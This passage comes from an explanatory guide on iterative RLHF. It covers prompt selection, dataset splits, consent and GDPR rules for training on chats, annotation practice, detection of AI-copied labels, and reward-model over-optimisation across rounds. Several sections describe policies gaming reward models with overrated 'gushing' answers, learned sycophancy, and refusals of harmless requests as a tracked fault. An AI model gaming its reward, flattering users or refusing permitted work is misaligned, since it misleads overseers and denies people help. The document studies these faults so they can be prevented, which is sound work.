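The cause was that the reward model's scores are not comparable from one prompt to another. They depended partly on style and length. Longer conversations systematically received lower scores, so the team mostly selected long chats when it had meant to select difficult prompts.

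It switched to variance, a measure of how widely the scores for one prompt spread. Suppose the model writes four answers to each of two prompts:

| | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −3.1, −3.0, −3.0, −2.9 | −3 | 0.005 |
| Prompt 2 | −1, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing by low average selects prompt 1, while choosing by high variance selects prompt 2. Shifting all four scores by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged, so a penalty that applies to every long conversation no longer affects the choice. Prompt 2 is also more useful for training, because the model sometimes answers it well and sometimes badly, and reinforcement learning can make the good answers more common. The four answers to prompt 1 have nearly equal scores, so comparing them teaches the model almost nothing.

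Choosing prompts by high variance also has drawbacks. It misses prompts on which every answer is equally bad, and variance can be high simply because the reward model is erratic. Nie and colleagues report no live test comparing the two methods. Elsewhere they describe choosing prompts with low scores or high variance, so they may not have abandoned low scores entirely. The argument about the scale is still convincing, and any team whose reward model learns from preference pairs has the same problem.

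### Dataset versions and honest tests

Every round changes the data, so a team needs to know exactly what each model trained on. A dataset version can be a fixed list of record IDs, together with the versions of the filters and guidelines that produced it. A list works better than a full copy because, when a user deletes a chat, the team can erase the text in one place and still see from the list which models trained on it.

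Meta names each reward model after the last batch of labels in its training data. This let the team test each model on later batches and see its accuracy fall. If the team had shuffled all the batches together and tested on a random portion, it would have missed this drop. The last model scored 74.6% on test pairs from the whole period, but its training data covered that same period. Training on earlier data and testing on later data gives a better estimate of how a model will perform in the next round.

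The team also has to keep related records on the same side of the split. In a ten-turn conversation, the record for turn ten contains the text of the nine turns before it. If each of the ten records has an independent 10% chance of going into the test set, there is a 65% chance that the conversation ends up in both training and test data. The model is then tested on text it was trained on, and its score comes out too high. For this reason, Nie and colleagues keep each conversation entirely on one side of the split. Near-duplicates cause the same leak, so a team should remove them before splitting.

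A stricter method is to split the data by user, so that all of a person's conversations go into either the training set or the test set. People repeat their requests, phrases and tastes from one chat to the next, and a reward model can learn that a particular person likes short replies or gives a thumbs-up to everything. If that person is also in the test set, the model will seem better at judging answers than it is. Splitting by user shows how well the model does with people whose conversations weren't in its training data.

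When training repeats in rounds, each user must stay permanently in either the training set or the test set. If a user is in the test set in round three and the training set in round five, the old test no longer measures performance on unseen users. The reward model and the policy must use the same split, because a reward model trained on the test conversations can pass what it learned to the policy through its scores. A simple solution is to compute the split from the account number with a fixed formula, store only the result, and remove the account number from the record.

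Test prompts go out of date as the product changes, and Meta replaces its own periodically. After each replacement, a team should run the old model on the new prompts too. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in score came from the model or the test.

### What providers' terms allow

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on ChatGPT chats unless the user opts out. Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether the company could train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for a project that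 tracks changes to online terms, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it.

The table compares the terms for consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude their business services by default.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What switching training off covers | New conversations | Future chats | Past and new chats, in future training |
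| How long the company keeps chats | Its notice on training gives no period | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Up to 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off |
| What it may use if a user gives feedback with training off | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats | The whole conversation |
| Chats it never trains on to improve its models | Temporary chats | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |

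The retention periods have exceptions. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a period of two years for chats that its safety systems flag and seven years for the safety scores.

The terms determine how a pipeline must handle consent. Under OpenAI's terms, opting out affects only new conversations, so a record could keep the consent status from the day of the conversation. Under Anthropic's, a user who opts out today also withdraws last month's chats, so the team must check the current setting whenever it builds a dataset.

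The exception for feedback affects the data as well as privacy. People who have opted out appear in the training set only through conversations they rated, so a team knows nothing about their unrated chats. Some of them probably do not realise that clicking a rating once can make the whole conversation available for training.

### What European regulators require

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to train on personal data. *AI system development* (2026), guidance from the French data-protection authority CNIL, covers systems that keep learning from their users as well as those trained once. According to the guidance, consent is often the best basis when a company collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing the service. Many private companies instead rely on "legitimate interest", as Google does when it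 uses chats to improve its models.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board that brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, explains how regulators should judge such a claim. The company must name a lawful, specific and real interest, such as developing a chatbot to help users. It must show that no less intrusive method would work and that it uses no more personal data than it needs. Regulators then weigh the company's interest against the rights and interests of the people whose data it uses.

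Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they expected training. The board also considers whether a company uses someone's data only to adjust the service for that person or to change it for all customers. Feedback loops usually change it for all customers, so a company cannot defend them as mere personalisation.

The board suggests safeguards that can tip the balance in the company's favour. A company can offer an unconditional opt-out before training begins, honour deletion requests that the law would let it refuse, or replace names and email addresses with invented ones. Replacing names also helps protect the partners, colleagues and relatives whom users discuss, who haven't agreed to the use of their data.

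Another suggested safeguard is to wait between collecting data and training on them, so that people have time to object. This conflicts with the need for fresh data. In one of Meta's A/B tests, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic produced 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from earlier versions. The test compared model versions, not days of delay, so waiting a week or two within one version might do little harm. But a product like Cursor, which retrains within hours, would lose the benefit of doing so if it waited long enough for people to object.

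A company may want to train on chats that it collected for another purpose, such as handling complaints. If it did not tell people that it might do this, CNIL expects a separate assessment of whether training is compatible with the original purpose, unless users give permission. The assessment covers the link between the two purposes, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards in place.

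### What deletion can and cannot undo

Deleting a record keeps it out of datasets the team builds afterwards, but does not change a model that has already trained on it. Anthropic tells users that it will not train future models on deleted chats, but that those chats remain part of finished models and of training runs already under way. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers at outside firms see them, and keeps those copies even when the user deletes the original.

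Disconnecting records in this way protects people's identities but makes their data harder to find. Under CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a company need not keep identifying details just to answer deletion requests, but it must let people supply information that could help locate their data. CNIL also advises keeping some details of where each item came from.

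Removing a person's data from the model itself is much harder. Training makes a huge number of small adjustments that spread each example's contribution across the model's weights. CNIL concludes that a company generally cannot identify the weights that correspond to one person. It considers research on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of particular examples, promising but not yet a general solution. A company can still question the model to see whether it has memorised something about the person. If the company can neither find a memorised detail nor rule one out, CNIL recommends telling the person so.

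The dependable remedy is to retrain without the record. CNIL says companies should consider this unless the burden would be disproportionate, and it allows them to handle many requests in one periodic retraining. They normally have one month to respond, which they can extend by two months for complex cases. A company that already retrains regularly is well placed to comply. At Meta's pace of three to six weeks per version, a request that arrives just after training starts would miss the next release but could take effect in the one after, at most about twelve weeks later.

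This works only if the old model's weights do not carry over. Meta starts each version's fine-tuning from Llama 3.1, so a deleted chat can drop out of that stage completely. A team that continues training from the previous version's weights keeps the chat's influence indefinitely. Either way, the team must also retrain any reward model that learned from the chat and remove the answers and labels that annotators derived from it. Even then, if an old model memorised a phone number from the chat and repeated it to another user, that user's conversation may be in the new training data, and the privacy filter has to catch the number there.

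If a company trained on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase that data. Where erasing only that data is impossible, the EDPB says regulators may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. A company therefore risks losing a whole dataset or model if it cannot tell which records came from which users, or which models trained on them.

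## Getting reliable labels from people

A feedback record can be complete and still contain a wrong label. How often this happens depends on what a team asks its annotators to do, how clearly it explains the task and how many people judge each answer. It also depends on whether annotators judge the answers themselves or use an AI model to do it, which most of them now have access to.

### Comparing, scoring and rewriting

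Scores from different people are hard to combine, because one annotator's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. A comparison avoids this problem, since the same person judges both answers. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on human feedback, that most teams train on comparisons and often keep scores only as background information. A team that has only scores can still build preference pairs by matching the best-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

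A comparison can also record how much better one answer is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early loop used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to pick a side even when two answers were about equally good. Their choices in those cases were close to random, but the reward model was trained only on which answer won, so these choices counted the same as clear wins.

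Rewriting an answer takes longer than choosing between two, but it helps when both are bad. In one of Meta's tasks, annotators mildly provoke a character to see whether it keeps to its instructions. They tag any reply that breaks the instructions and write a better one if both candidates fail. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as judged by an AI model, fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth, although other changes to the training probably contributed.

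A comparison does not show what was wrong with the losing reply, so Meta's annotators also answer specific questions. The team changes most of these questions as new features and faults appear, but it has always kept two: whether the reply refuses a harmless request, and whether it repeats a stock phrase. The team also discards pairs in which one reply is much longer or has many more emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to judge replies by either.

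### Finished chats and live chats

Annotators who read finished chats see what real users asked for but have to guess what those users wanted. Those who chat with the model themselves know what they want and can probe its weak spots, but they may not talk to it as real users would. Meta uses both methods. Its reward models are less accurate on pairs from live chats, even after training on labels from the same batch.

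When an annotator compares two replies at each turn of a live chat, the conversation can continue from only one of them. Teams collecting training data usually continue from the reply the annotator preferred, which gives them few examples of the model recovering from a bad reply. When Meta compares two versions of its model, it picks the reply at random so that neither version benefits from a conversation shaped by its own replies.

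Inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. Someone who has just expressed an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, which would teach the model sycophancy. Having a second person judge avoids this but is impractical in a live chat, because the conversation would have to stop at every turn. A team could instead have other annotators judge a sample of the live-chat answer pairs later and check whether their choices differ from those of the prompt writers.

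### Writing guidelines and keeping them stable

Guidelines help different annotators judge vague goals, such as "engaging" or "helpful", in the same way. They are most useful when two good qualities conflict. Suppose a cooking assistant gives one friendly, detailed answer that recommends leaving a curry out overnight and one curt answer that recommends refrigerating it. The guidelines might include a rule that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one, however well written. Without such a rule, some annotators will choose the friendly answer.

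To test draft labelling instructions, a team can give the same small batch to several annotators and read the cases where they disagree. If the annotators understood a rule differently, the team should rewrite it. If they understood it the same way but have different tastes, better wording will not help. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company, in which data arrive weekly for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches. The buyer aims to see the data improving the model by week four or five. Even a small contract costs about $500,000, so the buyer needs its training and testing code ready at the start. Otherwise it will find the problems in the labels after the contract has ended.

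Some biases are hard to prevent with guidelines because nobody thinks to mention them. Annotators tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and they can give too much weight to an answer's opening words.

A team that discovers such a bias has to choose between correcting the guidelines and keeping them stable. Meta changed its guidelines as little as possible, but adjusted them after versions V11 and V12 used far too many emojis. It changed the mix of training data at the same time, and emoji use fell in the next three versions. Labels collected before such a change still follow the old guidelines, so a team can have annotators relabel a few hundred old pairs under the new ones and count how many choices change. It can probably keep the old labels if 3% change, but should relabel or drop the affected kinds of pairs if 30% do.

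### Airbnb's labels from real support cases

Zhao and colleagues tested adoption decisions as training feedback as part of their Agent-in-the-Loop study at Airbnb, in which support agents labelled the model's work while helping customers. In the company's earlier offline process, people labelled past and simulated cases in spreadsheets and a separate labelling program. Producing an updated model took three months with that process and weeks with the new one.

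When a customer writes in, one model searches about ten thousand help documents, another ranks the results, and a language model drafts two replies from the best ones. The support agent then gives four kinds of label. In the pilot, 40 agents labelled more than 5,000 cases.

| Label | What the agent records | Agreement, offline process | Agreement, new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which draft is better, and by how much | 0.635 | 0.832 |
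| Adoption | Whether they used a draft, and why | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Knowledge relevance | Whether the documents behind the draft were relevant | 0.436 | 0.923 |
| Missing knowledge | What they needed that the system had not found | Not measured | Measured only in a later test |

Agreement here means that an agent's label matched what that agent then wrote to the customer, not that two agents gave the same label. Human reviewers and an AI model looked for contradictions, such as an agent marking a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then giving advice based on it. High agreement suggests that agents labelled carefully, but not that they were right, because an agent who misunderstood a policy could give the customer wrong advice and still label the documents consistently with it.

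The team trained its models on the new labels and compared them with its earlier models and with models trained on offline labels.

| Measure | Before | Offline labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 results that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
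| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

People preferred the new model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%, and agents adopted drafts 4.5% more often. However, the offline labels had already produced 40% to 70% of each gain in the table. The test cases also came from the new process, which may favour models trained on its labels. In a separate comparison, the labels helped small models most, raising the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.373 to 0.636, but that of a 70-billion-parameter one only from 0.632 to 0.644.

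Before training, an AI filter removed examples in which the reply ignored its instructions or the label seemed to contradict what the agent had done. It discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. When the team trained on the new labels without the filter, the system found 0.670 of the relevant documents, 0.394 of its top 8 results were relevant, and citation accuracy was 0.112, the same scores as when it was trained on the offline labels. The new labels may therefore have been better on these three measures only because of the filter. The filter made little difference to helpfulness.

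Another test on about 2,000 cases compared labelling during the conversation with labelling after it. Agreement on missing knowledge was 76.5% when agents labelled immediately and 63.9% when they waited. The other three labels were about equally good either way, so Zhao and colleagues recommend adding those after the customer has had a reply. This test also casts some doubt on the earlier results. Agreement on preferences was about 67% with either timing, far below the 83.2% in the main pilot and not much above the offline figure. Agreement on relevance stayed at about 95% even after a delay, so immediate labelling cannot explain why relevance labels improved so much over the offline process.

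Labelling takes up some of the agents' working time. Agents took a median of one to two minutes on each of the four labels, but occasionally much longer, and the average times add up to about 16 minutes per case. At 11 cases a day, this would be nearly three hours, although agents may have left the form open while doing other things. Zhao and colleagues report that the agents who labelled were about as productive as those who did not, but warn that people could tire of labelling over a longer period.

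### Correcting an agent while it works

When a model carries out a long task on a computer, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a model booking a train selects the wrong month at step three. An annotator who reviews the finished attempt can correct that step, but the next twenty steps all took place on the wrong page and show little about how the model would have continued on the right one.

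The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a way around this for a model that operates computers by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The annotator and the model work on a task together on a virtual computer. At each step, the latest version of the model proposes actions and gives its reasoning. The annotator accepts a proposal or replaces it with a better one, the computer carries it out, and the model proposes the next step from the resulting screen. The annotator can correct the month and immediately see what the model does next. ByteDance regularly updates both the model and the set of tasks so that annotators spend their time on the model's current weaknesses.

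The resulting data are nearly on-policy. ByteDance calls them strictly on-policy, but after a correction the model may be in a situation it would never have reached alone. They still contain many more of the model's own mistakes than recordings of people doing the task would. The main drawback is that a person has to watch every step.

ByteDance also wanted to record why people take each action. In a pilot, it tried adding the reasons to recordings afterwards, but found it almost impossible to reconstruct what people had been thinking. It now asks them to think aloud as they work. Airbnb's timing test also supports recording people's thoughts at the time. People can judge a text just as well later, because it is still in front of them, but they soon forget what they were thinking or looking for.

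### One annotator or several

Suppose three annotators judge the same pair of answers, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 84% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.75³, or 42%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 42%.

| Vote | Share of items | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
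| 3 to 0 | 44% | 96% |
| 2 to 1 | 56% | 75% |
| All items | 100% | 84% |

If annotators choose between two labels, are each right 75% of the time, and make errors independently, a unanimous label from three of them is 96% accurate, while a two-to-one majority is no more accurate than one annotator's label. A team with 3,000 labels to collect could label 3,000 items once each with 75% accuracy, or label 1,000 items three times each and take the majority vote with 84% accuracy. Keeping only the unanimous items would leave about 440 with 96% accuracy.

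Voting helps much less when annotators make the same mistakes. If all three annotators prefer a longer but worse answer on a quarter of the items and label the rest correctly, the majority is right 75% of the time, and every wrong label is unanimous. Calculating the majority's accuracy also assumes that each item has a right answer. When people disagree about which joke is funnier, the majority vote hides a real difference in taste.

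Nie and colleagues tested whether repeated labels are worth the cost for Meta's characters. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample from user traffic. The team trained reward models on different selections of these labels and tested each model both on pairs with one randomly chosen label and on pairs where all three annotators had agreed.

| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
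|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

One label per pair worked as well as three for training, at a third of the cost, because different annotators' mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. Single labels were almost useless for testing, since they hid most of the improvement. A second type of reward model, which takes both replies as input together, gave similar results.

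When a test label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Measured against labels that are 75% correct, it appears to rise only from 60% to 65%. Against labels that are 96% correct, it appears to rise from 68% to 78%.

A team can therefore use single labels for most of its training data and pay for several labels per pair on a smaller test set. But a test set of only unanimous pairs leaves out every disputed one. Meta's reward models improved by about four points on the unanimous pairs and hardly at all on the full set, so they seem to have improved only where people already agreed. Nie and colleagues also warn that their result concerns engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement even for training. Meta required agreement when annotators judged whether a character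 should send a picture at a given moment.

### Labels that annotators secretly produce with AI

Annotators' mistakes stop being independent if they all ask the same AI model for the answer. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise scientific abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used AI. However, summarising is an especially tempting task to hand to AI, and newer measurements vary widely.

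Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They found signs of AI use among more than 80% of participants on Mechanical Turk but fewer than 10% on Prolific, which many researchers use. The gap is too large to be chance, although each group had only about 50 people and nobody could confirm who had used AI.

The most direct evidence of how often online workers use AI on tasks comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 tasks they had submitted. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. The true rate could be higher, because most workers also used other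 AI services, or lower, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

These were mostly research studies, so the 1% may not apply to people who label AI answers for a living. Workers used AI more often on tasks that took longer and paid more, as expert labelling often does. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models. One said that people used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs for it, and another admitted to using it. A few anonymous accounts cannot show how common this is. AI use is also not the only threat to the labels, since a contractor for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose.

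Copied labels are dangerous in a feedback loop because they can look better than honest ones. Suppose two of the three annotators in the earlier example begin copying the same AI model, which is right on 70% of the items. Their two identical votes always win, so the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 70%. But all three annotators now agree on 60% of items, up from 44%, so a team that checked only agreement would think its labels had improved.

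When annotators consult an AI, the reward model learns the AI's preferences as if they were human. If the AI prefers tidy lists, the reward model learns to reward them and the policy writes more of them. In the next round, annotators who consult the same AI approve of the new policy. Test results also appear to improve, because the same annotators labeled the test set. If a contractor uses ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT's answers, the model is in effect rating its own work.

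### Detecting copied labels

When annotators write text, teams can look for telltale style, copied and pasted passages and impossibly fast work, though none of these is proof. According to Cox, the rules for people who review the work of OpenAI's contractors forbid AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and may not tell contractors what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes the checks harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for contractors to defend themselves against a false accusation.

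Many teams do little when they find AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 57% had excluded them, but 14% had kept at least some without marking them. Workers also rarely lose pay for breaking a ban on AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 payment decisions on AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, and the worker was paid in all 60.

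Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, they found no sign of AI use, but so few participants had used it when not asked to avoid it that the difference could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

Writing style cannot reveal AI use when an annotator only chooses between A and B, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions in the Prolific study involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose looking for agreement between annotators that an AI cannot explain. They have an AI model label the same items, then compare annotators only within sets of items that received the same AI label.

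Suppose the AI chose answer A on 1,000 pairs, but B is really better on 30% of them. Two honest annotators who are each right 75% of the time will agree on 62.5% of these pairs. One annotator's choice on one pair will match the other's choice on a different pair only 52% of the time. The extra 10.5 points come from something both people noticed and the AI missed. An annotator who copies the AI always chooses A. This matches an honest annotator's choice 60% of the time, whether or not they judged the same pair, so the extra agreement is zero.

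The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The method scored a real annotator above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods. This is accurate enough for deciding whose work to inspect, but not for dismissing anyone. The method works best if the team using it guesses which AI model the cheats are using, and it can miss people who combine the AI's answer with their own judgement. It also needs several annotators per item, so a team that trains on single labels should still send a random share of items to more than one person.

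Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining such evidence across many tasks to identify the few workers responsible for most AI-assisted submissions. In their data, removing the top 5% of AI users would have cut the share of these submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

### Using AI openly

Many labelling processes include AI by design. ByteDance's annotators start from the model's proposals, and Meta has AI rewrite some of the replies that its annotators compare. Airbnb uses AI to check labels but relies on human agents to identify missing knowledge, because this takes practical experience. In each case, the team knows what the AI contributed, so it can store this in the feedback record, measure the effect and leave the AI out where it does harm.

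Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on AI suggestions, even when these are wrong. A team can measure how much the AI influences its annotators by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of the items. If annotators agree with the AI 80% of the time when they see its suggestions and 65% when they don't, the suggestions are changing many of their decisions. Experts can then judge a sample of items to find out whether the AI is correcting the annotators' mistakes or adding its own.

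## Retraining the reward model and the policy each round

By the second round, a team has labels, a reward model and a policy from the first, and it must decide how much of each to reuse. It can train the new reward model on all its labels or only on the latest batch. It can score answers with the new reward model alone or combine it with older ones. It can also continue training the latest policy or go back to the original fine-tuned model, which has had no reinforcement learning.

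How developers retrain the reward model and the policy each round affects whether over-optimisation fades or keeps coming back. A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, and training the policy raises the score whether the increase comes from quality or error. Suppose a careful answer deserves a 3 and scores 3, while a gushing one deserves a 2 but scores 4. The policy learns to write gushing answers. In the next round, annotators reject these answers, and the retrained reward model scores them correctly. By then, however, the policy may have found another kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

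### A simulation of four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the options for all three decisions. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, which is tiny by current standards. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for human annotators. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. The team trained a new reward model on these labels, always from the same starting weights, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

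Every 300 steps, the gold model also scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts. The simulation treats this gold score as the true quality, so the researchers could track over-optimisation as it happened. A team with human annotators could do this only occasionally. The researchers ran nearly every configuration eight times with different random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept positive gold scores even at divergences that large. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

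| Decision | Option | Result by round four |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | All rounds | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| | Equal samples from every round, with the total held constant | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Latest round only | Much better than a single round of training |
| Reward model | Newest only | About as good as combining, when reward models are small |
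| | Average or lowest score across all rounds' models | Little gain with small reward models, much more with larger ones |
| | One model with averaged weights | Little gain |
| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model | Most robust |
| | A blend of the last round's starting and final weights | Steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover |
| | Latest policy | Worst, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

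### Which labels to keep

Keeping every label worked best in the simulation, and this seems to be mainly because the reward model had more labels to train on. By round four, the reward model that used all the labels had trained on four times as many as the one that used only the latest round's. When Wolf and colleagues held the total number of labels constant, a mixture of old and new labels did only slightly better than new ones alone. Ensuring that no prompt appeared twice in the mixture also made little difference.

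Keeping the data from earlier rounds takes more computing time. Over four rounds with 1,000 new prompts each, a team that keeps all its data trains its reward models on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 prompts, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 if it discards the old data each round. For most teams, the extra computing costs little compared with human labels.

The simulation leaves out one reason for discarding old labels, because its gold model stays fixed. In a real product, guidelines and users' tastes change, and an old label can become wrong. Meta's data on its character models are the best available evidence on how well old and new labels work together.

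### How fast a reward model goes stale

Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all labels up to a certain date, and tested each model on four dated batches. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of pairs from finished chats that the reward model ranked the same way as annotators did, and the second is the same percentage for live chats. Bold marks the latest batch in the model's training data.

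| Labels up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **72.5 / 60.8** | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | **72.1 / 64.4** | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | **72.5 / 62.8** | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | **74.2 / 66.9** |

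On finished chats, each reward model's accuracy fell by 11 to 16 points on the next batch, which came 25 to 41 days later. On live chats, the September and October models did barely better than guessing, which would score 50%. Adding the new batch to the training data restored accuracy every time, and accuracy on older batches never fell by more than 2 points from one model to the next.

The September model scored about the same on December's finished chats (57.5%) as on October's (57.2%). If tastes or answers had been drifting steadily, its score should have been lower in December. A more likely explanation is that each batch has peculiarities, such as which model versions wrote the answers, and that a reward model learns these along with the annotators' general preferences. Nie and colleagues also conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

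The table shows that a reward model can become unreliable in less than a month. It cannot show what would happen if Meta dropped its old labels, because every model was trained on all of them.

### Combining old and new reward models

A team can keep the old reward models and combine their scores instead of pooling labels. Suppose the models from three rounds score an answer 2, 3 and 7, and the 7 is a mistake. The average is 4, so the policy gains much less from the mistake than if it trained against the third model alone. If the team uses the lowest score, the policy gains nothing from the mistake. Both methods require running every model on every answer. Averaging the models' weights into a single model avoids this.

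Wolf and colleagues found that with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models' scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to training one model on all the labels. In earlier research on combining reward models, all the models learned from the same data, but each of these learned from a different policy's answers, so the older models were scoring text unlike anything in their training data. Meta's figures suggest this can be a serious problem, since averaging in the September reward model in December would include a model whose accuracy on live chats is close to chance.

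A team that still has its old labels therefore has little reason to combine models. Combining makes more sense if the team has lost or had to delete the labels but can legally keep the models.

### Where the policy should start

In the simulation, going back to the original model was the safest choice, even though it throws away thousands of steps of training. Policies that continued from the latest version over-optimised in the first round and again in the second, and never recovered.

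One cause is that long training makes a policy's answers more and more alike. If the policy writes nearly the same gushing answer every time, the new reward model has no better answer to reward, even if it now gives gushing answers low scores.

The other cause is accumulated drift. The KL penalty normally measures distance from the model that began the round. If each round continues from the latest policy, that reference point moves too, so the policy can move a moderate distance in every round and end up very far from the original without ever incurring a large penalty. After a restart, the penalty again measures distance from a model that has not been over-optimised.

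Restarting the policy doesn't erase the progress from earlier rounds, because the labels are kept. Answers that the first reward model scored too highly are now in the training data, marked as rejected, so the restarted policy gets less reward for producing them again. But each policy can improve only as much as one training run allows.

The blend is a compromise between the weights at the start and end of the last round. If a weight went from 1.0 to 1.4, an even blend starts the next round at 1.2. Wolf and colleagues found that results with this method improved steadily, especially with the larger reward models, and they suspect that with more rounds it could match or beat restarting.

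### How far the simulation applies

The evidence against continuing from the latest policy is weaker than it appears. The direct comparison used reward models trained on the equal samples rather than on all the labels, and a better reward model might have prevented the early damage. The KL penalty was also very weak. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 reduced a policy's reward by only 0.02 points. Anthropic's 2022 runs also had a weak penalty, but their divergence typically stayed below 100, which is below the level at which the simulated policies collapsed.

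Larger reward models did better throughout, and production systems use far larger ones than the simulation, where the reward model was about a sixth of the policy's size. Meta's character models and their main reward models both have 70 billion parameters. The simulation also makes the problem easier in some ways. Its gold model is perfectly consistent, while human annotators disagree, and its prompts came from one fixed public collection, while real users keep asking for new things. The ranking of the options is therefore more credible than any particular number, including the three rounds after which gains flattened.

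The loop is also not guaranteed to settle. Ideally, it would reach a reward model that stays the same when the team retrains it on answers from the policy it was used to train. Wolf and colleagues note that the known proof of such convergence requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers, which reinforcement learning does not ensure. They also compared the full distribution of scores, not just the averages, and found that in every round the disagreement between the reward model and the gold model grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

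### When retraining reinforces the error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic about repeated retraining. The policy writes the answers used to train the next reward model, so it influences how it will be scored later. Standard training ignores this influence and maximises the current reward model's score. Gauthier et al. prove that a policy that took the influence into account would, in effect, discount answers that the reward model currently overrates and favour those it underrates. The proof assumes that each dataset has a single best reward model, which is not true of large neural networks.

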